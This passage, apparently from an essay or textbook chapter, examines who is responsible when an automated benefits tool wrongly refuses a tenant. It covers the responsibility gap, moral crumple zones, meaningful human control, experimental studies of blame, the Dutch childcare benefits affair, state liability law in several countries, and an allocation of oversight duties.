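If the director retires, her successor deserves no blame for the refusal but still has to explain it and put it right. If the tenant's brother had lent her the rent, the office might owe her very little, but the director would deserve just as much blame.

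Keeping the five apart exposes some bad arguments. The caseworker's signature shows that she helped cause the refusal, but not that she deserves blame. Even if nobody deserves blame, it doesn't follow that the tenant should bear the loss.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine learns, there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible for its errors. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument:

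1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
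3. The manufacturer of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, because its rules change while people are using it. If it is a neural network, nobody can simply read what it has learned.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than she has or works too fast.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.
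6. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. It therefore has to deal with the gap.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system's behaviour had changed since delivery.

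The argument is weaker for a benefits office. The rent-support model stopped learning before anyone used it, so the third premise is only half true there. The fourth is mostly false, because a caseworker can read a payslip. Matthias discusses a similar way around the argument for software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert who checked every diagnosis could take responsibility, but the software is meant for places that have no expert. The rent-support office has caseworkers who did the whole job before the office had the model, so the sixth premise is doubtful too.

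A more general reply is that designers, buyers and managers can foresee the kinds of results their choices will have, even if they can't foresee the particular case. Anyone who knew that the 50,000 files contained only steady wages and pensions could have predicted that somebody with uneven earnings, like this fisherman, would apply.

Matthias rejects this sort of answer because, he says, statistics about how often a machine performs well don't guarantee against errors, so they don't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that they don't identify who could have prevented a particular error, but we don't always need to know that. A bus company that skips brake inspections is to blame for a crash even though it couldn't have known which bus would crash. Similarly, a director who knows that 3% of 8,500 recommendations are wrong, and removes the checks anyway, has accepted about 255 errors.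 Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

There may still be a gap in some cases. Suppose the office had tested the model well, asked about unpaid wages and given caseworkers enough time, but a fact that nobody had thought of led to a wrong refusal. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. This also happens without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, and says that society bears the cost of such accidents. The authority could likewise compensate the tenant and correct the decision without finding anyone at fault.

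A more common problem in offices is probably that many people are each slightly at fault. For example, the supplier tested the system on too few self-employed applicants, the buyer didn't ask about them, and a manager postponed the audit. Each can truthfully say the others could have prevented the error.

### The moral crumple zone

When several people had some control over a decision, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of a human operator who had limited control over it.

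One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that consider only their mistakes.

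*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) sorts failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures. Only one of the five concerns the person who signs. In the tenant's case, the caseworker's failure to open the note is a human failure, but giving her 18 seconds per file is a workflow failure, which retraining her would not fix.

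Chiodo and colleagues also argue that when a person and a machine pass a task back and forth, it becomes easier to explain how they reached the result but harder to say who is responsible for it. A caseworker who asks a language model ten questions about a file may know more than one who clicks "accept", but it may also be harder to tell afterwards which of her conclusions were her own.

People can feel responsible for an outcome they could not control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but the software let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

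An office could exploit this by giving caseworkers a second button that makes no practical difference, a pseudo-choice of the kind Faas and colleagues warn against. The experiment measured how participants felt after a simulation with no real victims, so it can't show how a caseworker would feel about a tenant's eviction.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that must hold for people to control an automated system in a way that makes them morally responsible for it. They wrote mainly about weapons, but both conditions can apply to an office.

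**Tracking**, the condition about control, requires the people, software and procedures together to respond to the reasons that matter in the situation. One way to test this is to change a relevant fact and see whether the result changes. The tenant and her neighbour have the same payslips, but his employer paid him in full, so the office should have refused him but not her. It refused both, so it wasn't tracking the difference that mattered. An image classifier failed in the same way. It distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

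The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it affects people. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the model misreads uneven earnings but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors. The caseworkers accept that the decisions are theirs but think the model can read any payslip. Neither group meets both parts of the condition. The office could fix this by making the supplier disclose the weakness and training caseworkers to look for it.

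This account doesn't require anyone to sign each decision. A caseworker's signature does not improve tracking if she would sign whatever the tool recommended. A simple program that compares an applicant's age with a legal minimum could meet both conditions without anyone supervising it, provided that an official understood it and accepted responsibility for it.

A system can meet both conditions and still treat people badly. If an authority wants to recover as much money as possible, and its software does that, its managers are in control of the system and deserve the blame for what it does.

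### Do people blame officials more for overriding?

An official may reason that if she follows the tool and is wrong, she can point to the recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the file will show that she ignored a warning. The law professor Harry Surden made this argument about judges who release defendants with high risk scores. It fits Albright's finding that bail judges became more lenient when a recommendation protected them from blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin claims, without testing it, that social workers are blamed either way, for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory tool.

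Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did test it in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, and found little support for it. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In the first experiment, with 2,765 Americans, people blamed the judge slightly more if he had received advice from an algorithm than if he had decided alone. Blame rose by 9% of the scale when he followed advice to grant probation and by about 6% when he overrode advice to imprison. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither kind of advice significantly changed blame.

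Some participants did react as Surden feared. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Others seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected his duty to think for himself, although Ozer and colleagues call this evidence less than robust.

The mistake in the scenario was always being too lenient, so the study can't show whom people would blame if a poor tenant were wrongly refused. The study also measures public opinion, and a caseworker may worry more about her supervisor than about the public.

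Evidence about doctors is less reassuring. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, to imagine judging a malpractice case. A cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

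| Raters | AI advised the standard dose: accepted | AI advised the standard dose: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI system advised a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received similar ratings. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario.

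A doctor who rejected the standard dose departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's recommendation, which may partly explain the lower rating. Officials in out-of-scope cases can be in the same position. Usual practice and the AI's recommendation are both to refuse a tenant whose payslips show 22,000, so a caseworker who grants support departs from both.

Two other experiments suggest that following an AI isn't always the best way to avoid blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered people less responsible for following advice from a human than from an AI, but didn't punish them any less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people with a reason to care how others saw them followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and performed worse. The recommendations were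 85% accurate, while the answers people gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

Together, these experiments don't show that the public generally punishes officials for overriding. But officials' fear of punishment can affect their decisions even if it is mistaken, and an office can make that fear justified by auditing only overrides. It would be fairer to audit equal random samples of followed and overridden recommendations, and to judge both by what the official knew and the reasons she recorded.

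### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's benefits department pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Software, officials, lawyers, judges and ministers all played a part, so the case is a good test of whether anyone can be held responsible.

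Much of the harm came from how the authority read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share lost the whole year's allowance. In an invented example, childcare costs 12,000, the allowance is 10,000, and the parent should pay 2,000 but can prove only 1,500. The authority would demand all 10,000 back. If it reduced the allowance in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would owe about 417.

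From 2013 the authority also used a learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of that time, one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this use of nationality discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

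The model did not select all the victims. In a group of cases known as CAF 11, a fraud team investigated a childminding agency, and the department stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a department lawyer, wrote in a memo that the department had acted wrongly in these cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the department's treatment of the families that August, but most of them waited years for redress. The memo became public only in 2020.

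The courts didn't stop it either. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the law allowed a proportionate amount, and it later acknowledged that it had kept to the earlier reading for too long.

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, but many parents waited years for a full assessment of their losses. In December 2024 Palmen became the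 junior minister in charge of the recovery scheme.

Nobody needs to understand how the model works to see who made the important choices. People chose nationality as an input, managers set aside a legal warning, and judges upheld a harsh reading that they later found the law didn't require. There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, but blame was spread among so many people that few faced personal consequences.

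The affair also differs from Elish's examples because, for years, most of the blame fell on the parents rather than on the officials who handled the files. This happened because the authority treated missing paperwork as evidence of fraud.

### What compensation law covers

If a reviewer overturns the tenant's refusal, the office pays the support it should have paid. That corrects the decision, but it doesn't cover the cost of losing her flat. Whether she can claim for that depends on the country:

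- **Germany.** The state is liable if an official culpably breaches a duty owed to the claimant. She can lose the claim if she carelessly failed to appeal. The state can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence.
- **The Netherlands.** Once a court has annulled a decision, the authority is generally liable for the loss it caused, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that a particular official was careless.
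- **England and Wales.** An unlawful decision doesn't by itself give a right to damages. The claimant needs a recognised wrong, such as negligence or misfeasance in public office, or a human rights claim. Misfeasance requires an official to have known that the act was unlawful, or to have been reckless about it.

These differences matter more when an authority uses a tool. If the caseworker reasonably relied on a recommendation, the English tenant may be unable to show that anyone committed a recognised wrong, which the Dutch tenant doesn't have to show. EU data-protection law (Article 82 of the GDPR) also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, which could include an automated refusal that Article 22 forbids. Article 82 doesn't cover a refusal that is wrong only because an official misread the benefits Act.

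Htin would judge negligence by a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that asking every applicant about unpaid wages costs the office 15,000 a year and would prevent 20 wrongful refusals, each causing a loss of 2,000. The expected loss is 40,000, so not asking would be negligent. But the tenant can make this argument only if somebody has counted the wrongful refusals. Htin also proposes presuming a developer negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard.

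The EU's new Product Liability Directive is less promising than it looks. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. An organisation that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer, so the directive could apply to an authority as well as to a supplier.

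However, it compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Its recitals state that pure economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. **A wrongly refused benefit is pure economic loss, so the directive doesn't cover it.**

A tenant who developed diagnosed depression after the refusal might have a claim for the illness. She would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her depression. Htin says that courts must presume the causal link if an AI system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under the directive, the claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so they wouldn't cover a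 model the office was already using by then.

The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Compensation for most people who wrongly lose a benefit therefore depends on national rules on state liability.

### Duties before, during and after a decision

Many people may share the blame for an error, so it is better to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Each duty in the table goes to the person who has the information and the power to carry it out. "Law" marks a binding duty, with its source, and "proposal" marks everything else. The AI Act duties apply if the system is high-risk, and they cover benefits tools from December 2027.

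| Who | Before | During | After | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Make the tool possible to oversee and disclose its known limits (law: AI Act). List groups missing from the tests (proposal) | Flag unfamiliar cases where the tool can detect them (proposal) | Monitor the tool and report serious incidents (law: AI Act) | Technical documentation for ten years (law: AI Act). Every version in use (proposal) |
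| Agency head | Assess high risks to people's data and rights (law: GDPR). Set workloads that leave time to read files (proposal) | Give caseworkers a route to someone with the power to decide (proposal) | Pay compensation that is due (law: national liability rules). Reopen similar cases (proposal) | Every warning and legal opinion, with a signed reply (proposal) |
| Tool's owner | Test on local cases, including invented files with missing facts (proposal) | Monitor the tool's operation (law: AI Act). Suspend recommendations affected by a change in the law (proposal) | Search for other people affected by the same error (proposal) | System logs for at least six months (law: AI Act). Test results and changes (proposal) |
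| Caseworker | Confirm that she holds the power to decide (law: administrative law) | Consider individual circumstances where she has discretion (law: administrative law) | Give reasons (law: in many countries). Report errors that may recur (proposal) | What she read, and why she followed or overrode the tool (proposal) |
| Reviewer | Have had no part in the original decision (law: in some countries) | Reconsider the facts and the law from the original documents (law: merits review) | Replace a wrong decision (law: merits review). Tell the tool's owner the cause (proposal) | The reason for every changed decision, in a form that staff can count (proposal) |

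It is fair to hold a caseworker to these duties only if the agency head has carried out hers. An office that allows 18 seconds for a file can't reasonably discipline a caseworker for missing a note in it. The head should have to keep records of workloads and warnings, even when they are embarrassing, because they would show who was at fault.

A signed reply to every legal warning would have been useful in the Dutch affair. Managers could still have rejected Palmen's memo, but one of them would have had to sign the rejection and give a reason. The parents' lawyers could later have asked for the manager's name and the reason.

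Six months is too short a time to keep the logs, because a tenant may discover the error only when a court rules in somebody else's case years later. Many of the Dutch parents needed evidence from long before. The office should keep what the tool showed the caseworker for as long as anyone can still challenge the decision or claim compensation for it. If storing personal data for that long creates risks, the office can allow only reviewers and courts to see it.
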